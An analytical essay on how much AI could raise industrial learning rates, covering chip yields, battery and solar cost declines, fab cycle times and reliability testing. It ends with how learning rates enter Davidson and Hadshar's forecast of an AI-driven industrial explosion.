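How much AI can speed up learning in an industry depends on how much data each unit provides, how much a trial costs, and how soon faults appear.

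| Industry | Data per unit | Cost of a trial | Delay before a fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very high, from hundreds of steps | Over $1,000 per test wafer | Often weeks or months |
| Batteries | High, but with almost no examples of the rarest faults | Low per cell, but life tests occupy equipment for a long time | Seconds for a bad weld, months or years for wear |
| Cars | High for automated machines, lower for manual assembly | Mainly lost output if the line slows or stops | Minutes for a bad fit, years for wear |
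| Robots | High for machined parts, but few humanoids so far | Low for a gear, much higher for a whole robot | Minutes for a wrong dimension, perhaps years for joint wear |

Fabs have the most data per unit, but much of the technology also works elsewhere. The foundry in *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026) keeps 26 kinds of information about defective castings, including serial number, cost, and the dates of casting and defect registration. Controllers on the two machines in the study also log every process step. Engineers could use such records to trace defects much as they do in a fab. This is harder in job shops, because each order differs from the last and there are few repeated cases to train a model on.

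Cheap trials help only if the results arrive quickly. A gear maker can cut a test gear, measure it and adjust the machine the same day, while a battery maker can afford a test cell but may wait a year to learn how long it lasts. AI has therefore changed battery testing more than trial costs alone would suggest, because it can predict the rest of a test from the first few weeks. The same approach might work for wear in robot joints, but it would first require running many joints to failure, as was done with the 41 batteries used to build Attia and colleagues' model. Few humanoid robots have done enough real work to provide that data.

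## Checking cost and yield records for a change

If AI had already raised learning rates, costs or defects would have started to fall faster with each doubling of output at the factories that adopted it. The American plant data showed mostly small productivity losses after adoption, but they don't measure learning curves. Testing for a steeper curve requires long records of cost and output from before and after adoption.

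### How to test for a break

A simple test extends the model that Lafond and colleagues used for forecasting:

change in log cost = −b × change in log N − s × F − d × A × change in log N + shock

Each change is from one year to the next, and N is cumulative production. F is 1 in the year the factory adopts AI and 0 in every other year, so s measures a one-time shift. A is 1 in every year after adoption and 0 before that, so d measures a lasting change in the learning exponent.

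Even a large change in slope is hard to detect this way. Suppose an analyst has 20 yearly changes from before adoption and five from after it, cumulative production grows by 30% a year, and random shocks move cost by about 5% a year. A rise in the learning rate from 20% to 30% adds 0.19 to the exponent, but the standard error of d is about 0.095, so the test would detect the rise only about half the time. If the shocks were as large as those in solar prices, the test would detect it only about a third of the time, even with unlimited data from after adoption, because the 20 changes from before adoption would leave the old rate too uncertain.

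A sudden one-time shift is much easier to find. A 52% fall in a single year is about five times as large as a typical yearly shock in solar prices. But if the same shift is spread over several years, the test may show it as a change in slope.

The analyst should take the adoption date from the factory's own records, because testing every possible year and reporting the largest break will often turn up one by chance. An analyst who does search across years should raise the usual threshold of about two standard errors to about three. Running the same test on similar factories that did not adopt AI also helps. If their curves bend in the same year, AI is probably not the cause.

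### Choosing what to measure

The data should be costs, because prices also include profit margins, which change with competition and shortages. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, estimated what it cost to make one common size of battery cell. Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, cost fell by 74%, from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage, while the average price fell by 88%, from $2,140 to $260. Part of the difference arises because the early cost data come mostly from around 2000, when the price had already fallen to $990. From that year on, price and cost fell by about the same percentage. Prices can therefore be a good substitute for costs while margins are steady, but an analyst cannot tell from prices alone whether margins were steady.

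The product also has to stay the same, or the unit of cost has to account for its improvement. The usable charge per cell roughly doubled in the cells Ziegler and colleagues studied, so cost per kilowatt-hour fell by 74% while cost per cell fell by only about half. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who switched from one to the other at the time of adoption would introduce a false break in the cost trend.

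Changes in input prices can hide learning. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the example of catalytic cracking units, the refinery equipment that turns heavy oil into gasoline. In constant dollars, matching the capacity of a 1942 unit cost only a third as much in 1955. Over the roughly five doublings of cumulative capacity in between, that is a learning rate of 20%. But construction prices had risen 2.2-fold, so the cost in ordinary dollars fell by only 27%, which gives a learning rate of 6%. (Both rates come from a line through just two points, so neither is precise.)

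Costs can follow a learning curve because factories get larger, even without any learning. Hirschmann notes that a plant with twice the capacity may cost only 1.6 times as much to build. Cost per unit of capacity then falls by about a fifth with each doubling of plant size, which is almost the same as the usual learning rate. If a company adopts AI when it opens a much larger factory, the test needs a separate term for plant size.

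Demand is harder to rule out as an explanation, because cheaper products sell more. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, asks whether the straight lines in such records show learning from production at all. The test is most convincing when a company timed its adoption of AI for reasons unrelated to its sales.

### How earlier automation affected the slope

Factories automated long before machine learning, and Hirschmann reported flatter learning curves where machines did more of the work. The figures come from aircraft makers and measure direct labor hours per plane.

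| Share of assembly by hand | Share of machine work | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 25% | 75% | 10% |

Hirschmann's explanation was that people learn, so a process with fewer people has less capacity for learning. A worker rivets panels faster with practice, while a conventional machine tool runs at the speed its engineers set. The three rates would result if each doubling of output cut assembly hours by 25% and machine hours by only 5%.

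Automation can lower unit cost even if it also lowers the learning rate. Suppose an automated line starts at half the unit cost of a manual one but has a learning rate of 10% instead of 20%. The manual line needs almost six doublings of cumulative output to catch up, so a company that cared mainly about the next few years would choose the automated line. Compared with the manual line's cost curve, the automated line's starts lower but has a flatter slope.

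Machines that improve from data could reverse the pattern. If a controller learns from every part a machine makes, machine hours no longer depend on a fixed setting, and the company can quickly copy the improvement to all its other machines. In the example, if machine hours fell by 25% per doubling, as assembly hours do, a process with 75% machine work would have a learning rate of 25% instead of 10%. That would be above the rate for the most labor-intensive aircraft work. To exceed 25%, machine hours would have to fall faster than assembly hours.

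Highly automated plants improved before AI because their engineers kept learning. Catalytic cracking units need few workers, yet by 1951 the world's units were processing about a third more oil than their designers had planned. For one unit, the time needed to process 100,000 barrels fell by about 10% with each doubling of cumulative output. Engineers found the part that limited the whole unit, improved it and moved on to the next. Progress slowed as they ran out of bottlenecks that were cheap to remove. AI could speed up this work, but it would run out of them too.

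Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) linked early yield gains to engineering work rather than volume. It also found that introducing a new process disrupts learning on existing ones, because debugging the new process takes scarce engineers away from them.

If AI tools do a substantial share of engineers' work, yields on an older node should keep improving while the fab introduces a new one. A smaller slowdown in that improvement at each introduction would be good evidence that AI had relieved the shortage of engineers, and it might appear years before anyone could measure a change in the long-run slope of the learning curve.

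The same study identifies other possible causes of a break. Fabs introduced new processes more successfully when they had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the factory and when both used the same equipment. Management priorities may also matter. In a Berkeley study described by Semiconductor Digest, fabs that emphasized strict process control tended to have higher yields than those that concentrated on removing particles. A company that reorganized its development in the same year it adopted AI could easily give AI too much credit.

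The historical learning rate for chips already includes the effects of decades of better software. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery linked significant advances in chip design and manufacturing to the industry's own use of computing. To raise the learning rate, AI would have to improve on the gains from earlier software.

### How much past cost declines owed to factory learning

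A cost record can also show which activities lowered cost, and so where AI would have the most effect. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, did this for solar modules, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012 (in 2015 dollars). They started from an equation that, in simplified form, is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (module power × yield)

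For each variable, they multiplied the costs it affects by the logarithm of its change. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module converts to electricity, affects all three kinds of cost. Between 1980 and 2001, it rose from 8% to 13%. The three costs together averaged about $12.30 per watt over the period, by a method suited to steep declines. The contribution of efficiency is therefore about

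12.3 × ln(13/8) = $6.0 per watt

or 24% of the total fall of $25. Unlike a fitted learning curve, this calculation does not rely on a correlation between cost and output.

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each variable to a broader cause. Improvements that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line counted as research and development. Savings from bigger plants and bulk purchases counted as scale. Learning by doing covered only small improvements from routine production. Ziegler and colleagues used similar definitions for battery cells.

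| Cause of the fall in cost | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

Learning by doing is the smallest item in both columns, but its size depends on the definition. The 7% for solar is the contribution of yield, which rose from 75% to 95%. Kavlak and colleagues counted larger wafers and lower silicon use as research, but acknowledged that routine production may have contributed to both. Assigning both entirely to learning by doing would raise its share to about 32%. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the low figure for batteries, 2%, partly to the narrow definition and partly to automation, and they had few reliable data on yields. Research was still the largest cause under nearly all the alternative assignments they tried.

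These shares suggest how much AI could raise the learning rate by improving each activity. Solar modules had a learning rate of about 20%, or an exponent of 0.32. If the exponent divides roughly as the fall in cost does, learning by doing accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.32. Doubling its contribution would then have raised the learning rate from 20% to about 21%, while doubling the contribution of research would have raised it to about 30%.

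AI that helps researchers could therefore have a much larger effect on the measured learning rate than AI that only improves routine factory work. The effect might still depend on sales, because companies use sales revenue to pay for much of their research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the fall in solar costs came from scale, learning by doing and private research, all of which market growth encouraged. They assume that private companies were responsible for half of the gains from research.

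Solar modules and batteries may be a poor guide to chips, whose yield starts far lower. Raising yield from 75% to 95% cuts unit cost by only 21%, while a chip's yield ramp can cut it by far more. Ziegler and colleagues found that over 90% of the research contribution for batteries came from chemistry and materials science. AI that finds better battery materials could therefore raise the measured learning rate without changing anything in the factory.

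### What yields and defect densities can show

Chipmakers rarely publish unit costs, so outsiders have to rely on yield and defect density. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) divides yield into line yield, the share of wafers that survive the whole process, and die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that work. Manufacturers sometimes scrap doubtful wafers early, which lowers line yield but raises die yield.

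Suppose a fab finishes 95 of every 100 wafers, and 80% of the chips on them work. It then starts scrapping ten more of every 100, on which only 30% of the chips would have worked. Die yield rises to 86%, but the fab makes 4% fewer working chips. Scrapping the wafers early saves the cost of their remaining steps, which may or may not make up for the lost chips. An AI system that got better at spotting bad wafers would raise die yield in this way even if it prevented no defects.

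Defect density is better than yield for comparing products because it accounts for chip size. But when defect density falls by a steady percentage, the cost of a working chip falls by a smaller percentage each time. For a 1 cm² chip, going from 0.5 to 0.25 defects per cm² cuts that cost by 22%, while going from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts it by only 5%.

Companies also usually compare nodes by calendar time, such as the number of quarters before mass production. The learning rate depends on the number of wafers processed, so a fab that processes more wafers each quarter can learn faster per quarter even if it learns less from each wafer. In the following example, defect density halves on both nodes.

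| | Older node | Newer node |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative wafers at the start | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cumulative wafers at the end | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Time taken | 4 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Fall in defect density per quarter | 16% | 21% |
| Fall in defect density per doubling of wafers | 29% | 21% |

The newer node improves faster per quarter but has the lower learning rate. Here, a company could truthfully report its fastest defect reduction ever. Customers benefit from earlier availability, but the extra wafers cost money, and the faster schedule is no evidence that AI has helped the company learn more from each wafer.

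### The newest process nodes

The most encouraging recent statement comes from Intel's chief financial officer, who said in August 2026 that defect density on 14A, the node after 18A, was falling faster than expected and that the company's learning was its best since the 22 nm node (Herm, *Thin Films This Week*, 2026).

The comparison with 22 nm weakens the case for AI. Intel brought that node into production around 2011, before the current wave of machine learning. If 14A is the best since then, 22 nm was presumably at least as good. Two of the nodes in between, 14 nm and 10 nm, ran late, so 14A may be a return to Intel's earlier standard. Intel's statement also doesn't include the defect densities or wafer counts needed to calculate a learning rate.

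Herm credits lithography and thin films. Intel's newest lithography machines can print some patterns in one exposure instead of several, which removes the errors from aligning one exposure with the next. Herm infers that the deposited films and the polishing steps must also be working well. The article also mentions faster process control, without stating whether it involves machine learning. A new lithography machine could easily affect defects more than any AI tool adopted at the same time.

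TSMC also reported improving yields on A14 in July 2026. Shilov (2026) writes in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that the node is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage of development. But even risk production, the small early runs before a process is fully proven, will not begin until 2027, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. All the learning so far has come from development wafers, so nobody can yet fit a production learning curve for A14.

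TSMC made a similar comparison in 2020, when it said that N5 had a lower defect density than N7 at the same stage. If each node starts somewhat better than the last, A14's lead over N2 may simply continue the old trend. Only an unusually large lead would indicate a break from that trend, and judging whether the lead is unusual requires figures from many nodes.

Intel's 18A node shows how little a single defect density can reveal about yield. Intel said in September 2024 that the node had fewer than 0.40 defects per cm², which would give a yield of at least 67% on a 1 cm² chip if random defects were the only problem. Almost two years later, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) covered a report that Intel had only just solved the problem of yields varying from wafer to wafer. The article's summary described Intel as "still not out of the woods," although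 the report put production at up to 15,000 wafers a month.

Samsung's 2 nm node is another reason for caution. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer because TSMC's 2 nm capacity is short, but Lee (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, presents yield as the deciding factor. Equipment and software suppliers sell AI tools to all the leading chipmakers, so if those tools now determined how fast a fab learned, the differences between Intel, TSMC and Samsung should be shrinking. The quality of each company's process and engineering probably still matters more than the tools, although a company might also use the same tools much better than its rivals.

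All these statements come from companies that want customers or from journalists who rely on those companies, and none isolates the effect of AI. Chipmakers could probably isolate it, because they know how many wafers they have processed, how many defects each layer had and when each fab installed each tool. A company that makes the same node in two fabs could compare their defect densities at equal numbers of wafers processed, before and after one fab adopted an AI system.

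### When AI only offsets a slowdown

AI may have had an effect even if the record shows no break, because chips keep getting harder to improve. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. They measured effort as research spending divided by researchers' wages, so the increase does not just reflect higher pay. The industry kept up a fairly steady pace only by doubling its effort about every ten years.

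Suppose progress on chips needs 7% more research effort each year to continue at the same speed. For decades, companies meet this need by hiring more researchers. Then the number of researchers starts growing by only 2% a year, and AI supplies the rest of the effort. Ten years later, AI does 38% of the research, yet the cost record shows no change. Without AI, progress would have slowed to 62% of its former speed, and an improvement that used to take two years would take more than three.

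The work still seems to be getting harder. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that advanced processes keep growing more complex, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). This is consistent with AI offsetting part of a slowdown, but also with AI contributing nothing.

The price of computing has in fact fallen more slowly since machine learning spread. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, collected performance scores and prices for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. They fitted a line to the logarithm of performance per dollar and allowed its slope to change in 2005 and again in 2015:

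log performance per dollar = β0 + β1 × year + β2 × (years since 2005) + β3 × (years since 2015)

The last two terms are zero before their starting dates. The yearly rate of improvement is β1 at first, β1 + β2 after 2005 and β1 + β2 + β3 after 2015. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 because around then smaller transistors stopped reducing power use as they had before, and 2015 to space the breaks evenly. They conclude that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

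The date of the slowdown depends on the measure. CPU speed on a single task began to improve more slowly after about 2005, when heat stopped designers from raising clock speeds. The number of tasks a CPU completes in a given time kept improving at its old pace until about 2015, because designers put more processors on each chip. An analyst who looked only at single-task speed would date the slowdown about ten years too early for most server work.

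These results are weak evidence against a large recent acceleration from AI. The data end in 2022 and cover prices instead of costs, and a CPU's performance depends on its design as well as its manufacturing. The slowdown might have been worse without machine learning. Much of the world's computing has also moved to graphics processors and other specialized chips, and Coyle and Hampton credit these chips and cloud services for the continued rapid fall in the price of computation.

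More recently, Davidson and Hadshar estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which means its price falls by 29% a year. The learning rate this implies depends on how fast output grows. If cumulative output rises by 30% a year, price falls by 60% with each doubling of output, but if cumulative output doubles every year, price falls by only 29% per doubling. The AI boom has greatly increased demand for AI chips, so it could lower their measured learning rate even if better tools were helping engineers learn more from every wafer.

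To tell whether AI offset the growing difficulty of improvements or had no effect, an analyst would need to know how much human work each improvement took. If the engineers' hours and test wafers needed to halve defect density kept rising as before, AI would have changed little. If they leveled off or fell while the problems grew harder, AI would be a plausible cause, although the analyst would still have to rule out better equipment. A chipmaker could check this with its own records long before it had enough data to measure a change in the learning rate.

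## Counting the delays and limits that computation does not remove

A chipmaker with unlimited AI engineers would still have to wait months for its wafers. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that reasoning, coding and analysis no longer limit science, and concludes that physical evidence, validation and the choice of what to test become the harder constraints. In a factory, some of these constraints only delay learning, so cost falls later but after the same number of units. Others reduce how much the factory learns from each unit.

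### Waiting for wafers

The usual figures for cycle time come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, whose article *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (Yinug, 2021) gives about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, plus up to six weeks for assembly, packaging and testing. Newer figures are similar. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to make 2 nm chips, gives 120 days, or about 17 weeks, as typical for that node. At that pace, engineers could run only three experiments a year if each one had to go through the whole process and depended on the result of the last.

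Much of this delay has nothing to do with physics. As an article on EmbeddedRelated explains, wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting in front of machines. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is

processing time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

where utilization is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80% utilization, a wafer waits four times as long as the machine needs to process it, and at 90% it waits nine times as long. Fabs accept these queues because idle machines are so expensive. During the chip shortage of 2021, Bain & Company estimated that running at full capacity would raise a fab's output by a few percent but stretch production from about three months to as many as six.

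Waits also depend on how irregular arrivals and processing times are, so AI could shorten the queues by scheduling wafers better and predicting breakdowns. In 2017, Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, said that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average, while the best took 0.8 (quoted by EmbeddedRelated). For a chip with 80 layers, an average fab that matched the best would save 16 to 56 days.

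Fabs can also let urgent lots jump the queue. Rapidus promises to finish these in 15 days and ordinary lots in 50. Urgent lots make the others wait longer, so a fab can speed up a few experiments this way but not everything it makes.

To reach 50 days, Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, so that they don't have to wait for a batch to fill. Other fabs run some steps in batches. Slides by Rapidus's Ishimaru cite a simulation from 2000 in which this change cut cycle time by 40%, or by 60% when lots also shrank from 25 wafers to 13. According to Tom's Hardware, Rapidus also feeds data from each wafer into AI models and expects this to speed up yield learning. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* reports that the drawback is that some machines process fewer wafers and the equipment costs more.

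The first results are mixed. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus had working transistors 12 days after its first wafers entered the fab. This was possible because transistors can be tested before all of a chip's wiring is in place. But the company is reportedly having trouble combining its transistors into SRAM, the fast memory built into processors (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It still plans to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*). Short cycles evidently do not remove process problems by themselves. But one company with no experience of mass production is a weak test, and Rapidus might be further behind with slower cycles.

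Testing several ideas at once saves time as well. Suppose a new process requires five decisions with two options each, and the best option always depends on the earlier decisions. Testing both options for one decision at a time takes 10 lots and 600 days, at 120 days per round. Testing all 32 combinations at once takes only 120 days but uses 32 lots, so the fab learns faster but gets less information from each wafer. A good simulator could avoid this trade-off if it correctly ruled out three quarters of the combinations, since the fab would then need only eight lots and 120 days.

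### How much faster a whole project becomes

Fabrication is only one stage of a chip project, and AI will speed up some stages much more than others. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, combines them with a simple formula:

new time = sum of (each stage's share of the old time / its speedup) + overhead

The old time counts as 1, and the overhead is extra work such as recording what has passed which test. Wang's central scenario for a chip, from specification to tested device, is as follows.

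| Stage | Share of old time | Speedup | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and writing the design | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
| Fabrication, assembly and production test | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished design | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Overhead | | | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 68% |

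Design runs four times faster, but the whole project runs only 1.47 times faster (1 / 0.68). If design took no time, the overall speedup would rise to only 1.56 times. If all three stages before fabrication took no time, it would be about 3.3 times.

All the inputs are assumptions, not measurements, and Wang does not present the results as a forecast. More cautious assumptions give a speedup of 1.16 for the whole project, and more optimistic ones give 2. The central result assumes a speedup of only 1.03 for fabrication. If that whole stage sped up as much as Rapidus promises for its wafers, from 120 days to 50, the central result would rise to 1.76. The formula also treats the stages as sequential, although they overlap in real projects.

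The formula leaves out repeated passes through the fab. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. If each of the other 86% needs one more pass of 26 weeks, Yinug's upper figure for making and testing a chip, the average delay across all projects is 22 weeks. Halving the share of failures would save an average of 11 weeks, as much as cutting a 17-week cycle time by almost two thirds. AI that checks designs more thoroughly could therefore save more time than AI that writes them faster, though Wang offers no evidence that today's agents reduce the number of redesigns.

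### Reaching the yield ceiling

A fab can save only so much per chip by raising yield, however quickly its wafers move. A 1 cm² chip costs a third less at 90% yield than at 61%, and reaching 100% would save only another 10%. Going from 61% to 100% would cut the cost per chip slightly more than two doublings of output would at a 20% learning rate.

A fab that reduces defects faster reaches this ceiling sooner. Suppose this chip's defect density starts at 0.5 per cm² and falls with each doubling of output, by 30% without AI and 50% with it. If the cost per wafer stays the same, the cost of a working chip falls as follows.

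| Doubling of output | Fall in cost without AI | Fall in cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 22% |
| Second | 10% | 12% |
| Third | 7% | 6% |
| Fourth | 5% | 3% |
| Fifth | 4% | 2% |

From the third doubling on, the fab with AI has the lower learning rate, although its chips are still cheaper.

Reducing defects can save more on large chips. At 0.1 defects per cm², eliminating all defects would cut the cost of an 8 cm² processor by 55%. For smaller chips on a mature process, further savings have to come from cheaper wafers. Wang cites a 2026 McKinsey analysis that associates AI with 3% to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. If equipment makes up half of a wafer's cost, a 5% throughput gain lowers the wafer's cost by 2.4%, but only if the faster machines were limiting the fab's output.

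A new process node usually starts again at a low yield, so AI could shorten the climb to commercial yield once per node. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that this climb took three to six months at mature nodes and now takes about a year at advanced ones. Rapidus hopes to return to three to six months, which would bring the savings forward by at least half a year at each node but would not make the eventual savings larger.

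### Slow and rare faults

Some chips pass every test in the factory and fail years later. To find such faults early, engineers run chips under harsher conditions than customers will, most often at higher temperatures. For many kinds of wear, the standard formula for how much faster the chip ages is

exp((E / k) × (1 / normal temperature − 1 / test temperature))

with temperatures in kelvins. E, the activation energy, measures how strongly heat speeds up the fault, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 47 days of testing stand for ten years of use.

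This way of shortening the wait depends on correct assumptions about the physics. If E is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same 47 days correspond to less than three years. A fault that heat does not speed up may not appear during the test at all. Once engineers have run some chips to failure, AI could help by recognizing early signs of wear, as it does for batteries.

Measuring how often rare faults occur is limited by production volume rather than time. To show with 95% confidence that a fault affects fewer than one chip in a million, a company has to test about three million chips without finding it, because each chip without the fault provides very little evidence about how often it occurs. At 500 working chips per wafer, that takes 6,000 wafers. At 30 per wafer, which is realistic for a very large processor, it takes 100,000.

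Physical models can reduce the number of chips engineers need to test, provided the fault is an extreme value of something they can measure. Suppose wire widths follow a bell curve, and wires break if they are more than 4.75 standard deviations narrower than average, which happens to about one in a million. Engineers can estimate the average and the spread from a few thousand measurements, then use them to predict the failure rate. The prediction fails if the wires break from a cause the bell curve does not describe, such as a dust particle.

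AI can also cut the cost of routine testing in ways that reduce what a manufacturer learns. Wang describes a proposal, from a study at the chipmaker NXP, to drop 42% to 74% of the tests for some devices. NXP's products went through 41 to 164 tests each. Testing time would not necessarily fall by as much, since some tests take longer than others. If only a dropped test would have caught a rare fault, the company could ship the bad chip to a customer and would lack the data it needs to fix the cause.

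### Recording what operators know

An AI model can learn only from what a factory records. *AI and the future of epitaxy* (Bastiman and Lorente, 2026) describes a project to apply AI to epitaxy, the growth of a crystal film on top of another crystal. The machines, which belonged to the Paul Drude Institute in Berlin, grew films of gallium nitride, a material for LEDs and power electronics. Scientists largely understand the physics, but much of the skill of applying it existed only in the operators' experience. The machines also worked in isolation and recorded data in inconsistent units.

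Advanced chipmaking depends on unwritten skill too. Rapidus licensed its 2 nm process from IBM. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 150 Rapidus engineers spent time at a research complex in New York state to learn the process, so written recipes were evidently not enough.

Bastiman and Lorente's company, Bizmuth, built software that collects every machine's actions and measurements in a common record. The company had few labeled images of the growing crystal surface, so it used simulation to generate more. A calibration that took an operator about two and a half hours now takes about 30 minutes. The same procedure then worked the first time on a second machine from a different manufacturer.

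The result on the second machine matters more for learning curves because it suggests that a company could copy a recorded skill to all its similar machines. But Bizmuth sells the software, and it reports no change in film quality or yield. Two laboratory machines are also much simpler to connect than a fab. Unwritten knowledge looks like an obstacle that companies can remove with enough work, which would bring a one-time shift.

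### Too many ideas to test

AI can produce more ideas than scientists have the equipment to test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, adds that physical experiments or data collection were the main constraint for almost a quarter of all respondents and closer to a third in engineering and the physical sciences.

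The survey covered scientists, not factories, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruitment through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users. A longer backlog is also not necessarily a loss. A laboratory with time for five experiments is no worse off with 50 good ideas than with five, as long as it can tell which five to test.

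Wang gives a condition for keeping up with the tests, which in simplified form is

proposals per week × share tested × hours per test < machine hours per week

Suppose a fab's engineers propose 200 process changes a week, each test takes 10 machine hours, and the fab sets aside 600 machine hours a week for tests. The fab can run 60 tests a week, enough for 30% of the proposals. If AI raises the number of proposals to 2,000, the fab can still run only 60 tests, enough for 3%. The additional 1,800 proposals help only if AI also gets better at choosing which ones to test. The fab could set aside more machine hours for tests, but it would then have fewer wafers to sell.

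Codreanu told Gamble that AI could well help with this choice, for example by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and expected value. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up some fields more than others, depending on how well they remove bottlenecks in validation. The same is probably true of the steps within a fab. Engineers can measure a film's thickness within minutes and try again, so AI should speed up deposition before it speeds up the search for faults that appear only in finished chips.

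### When delays also raise unit cost

Cycle time, reliability tests and scarce testing capacity mainly slow learning in calendar time. These delays would only take time if a company stopped production while it waited for results. In practice it keeps producing with the old recipe, so it also makes more units before each improvement. The yield ceiling, rare faults and unrecorded skill reduce what the company gains from each unit.

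Suppose a factory has a learning rate of 20%, but the lessons from each unit take effect only after a delay. Its cost today depends on its cumulative output at an earlier date. The delay raises cost more when cumulative output doubles quickly.

| Time for cumulative output to double | Extra cost from a 120-day delay | Extra cost from a 50-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 3% | 1% |
| 1 year | 8% | 3% |
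| 120 days | 25% | 10% |
| 60 days | 56% | 20% |

While the doubling time stays constant, the delay adds a constant percentage to cost, which shifts the learning curve up but leaves the learning rate at 20%. If output starts to double faster, that percentage grows and the measured learning rate falls below 20% until the doubling time is constant again.

Shorter cycle times therefore become more valuable as cumulative output grows faster. If cumulative output grows by 30% a year, cutting the delay from 120 days to 50 lowers unit cost by less than 2%. If it doubled every 120 days, the same cut would lower unit cost by 12%.

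## Putting a change in learning into an AI takeoff forecast

Output could keep doubling every few months only if factories built most of their own equipment. In some forecasts of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and then the wider economy, robots run by AI would build more robots and the machines and factories they need. Physical production would then grow ever faster in an "industrial explosion", and the learning rate would affect how fast the whole industry grows. Robots that cost half as much to make can double their number in about half the time, and the extra production lowers their cost again.

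### Davidson and Hadshar's forecast

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and very small machines eventually replace the robots. The forecast for the second stage depends on how long the first doubling of the robot stock takes and how quickly later doublings get shorter.

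They estimate that the first doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labor as capable as top human experts. One of their methods is to estimate how fast factories could build more factories. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital, so if they had made nothing but more capital, they would have needed about two years to double it. New factories often take more than a year to build, and people's wages add to the cost. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI might manage them well enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

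The other way is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 is based on renting factory space, and a fast-growing industry would have to build new factories and pay for them within a year or two instead of perhaps ten. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labor lowers it to about one year.

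Both estimates are rough, and the appendix that contains them ends by suggesting "a few years" rather than one year. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Humanoid robot output has grown much faster, but it started from a tiny base and used parts and factories that other industries supply.

For the second number, Davidson and Hadshar assume that the growth rate doubles whenever robots become twice as easy to make. From learning curves in other industries, they conclude that each such improvement will probably take one to five doublings of the robot stock, which corresponds to a learning rate of 50% to 13%. The usual 20%, which halves cost in about three doublings, is well within that range.

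### Research effort in place of units

In the table behind this range, the figures for Moore's law (0.2), agriculture and the whole economy reflect research effort rather than the amount produced. The figures for chemicals, hardware and energy come from the production records of Nagy and colleagues.

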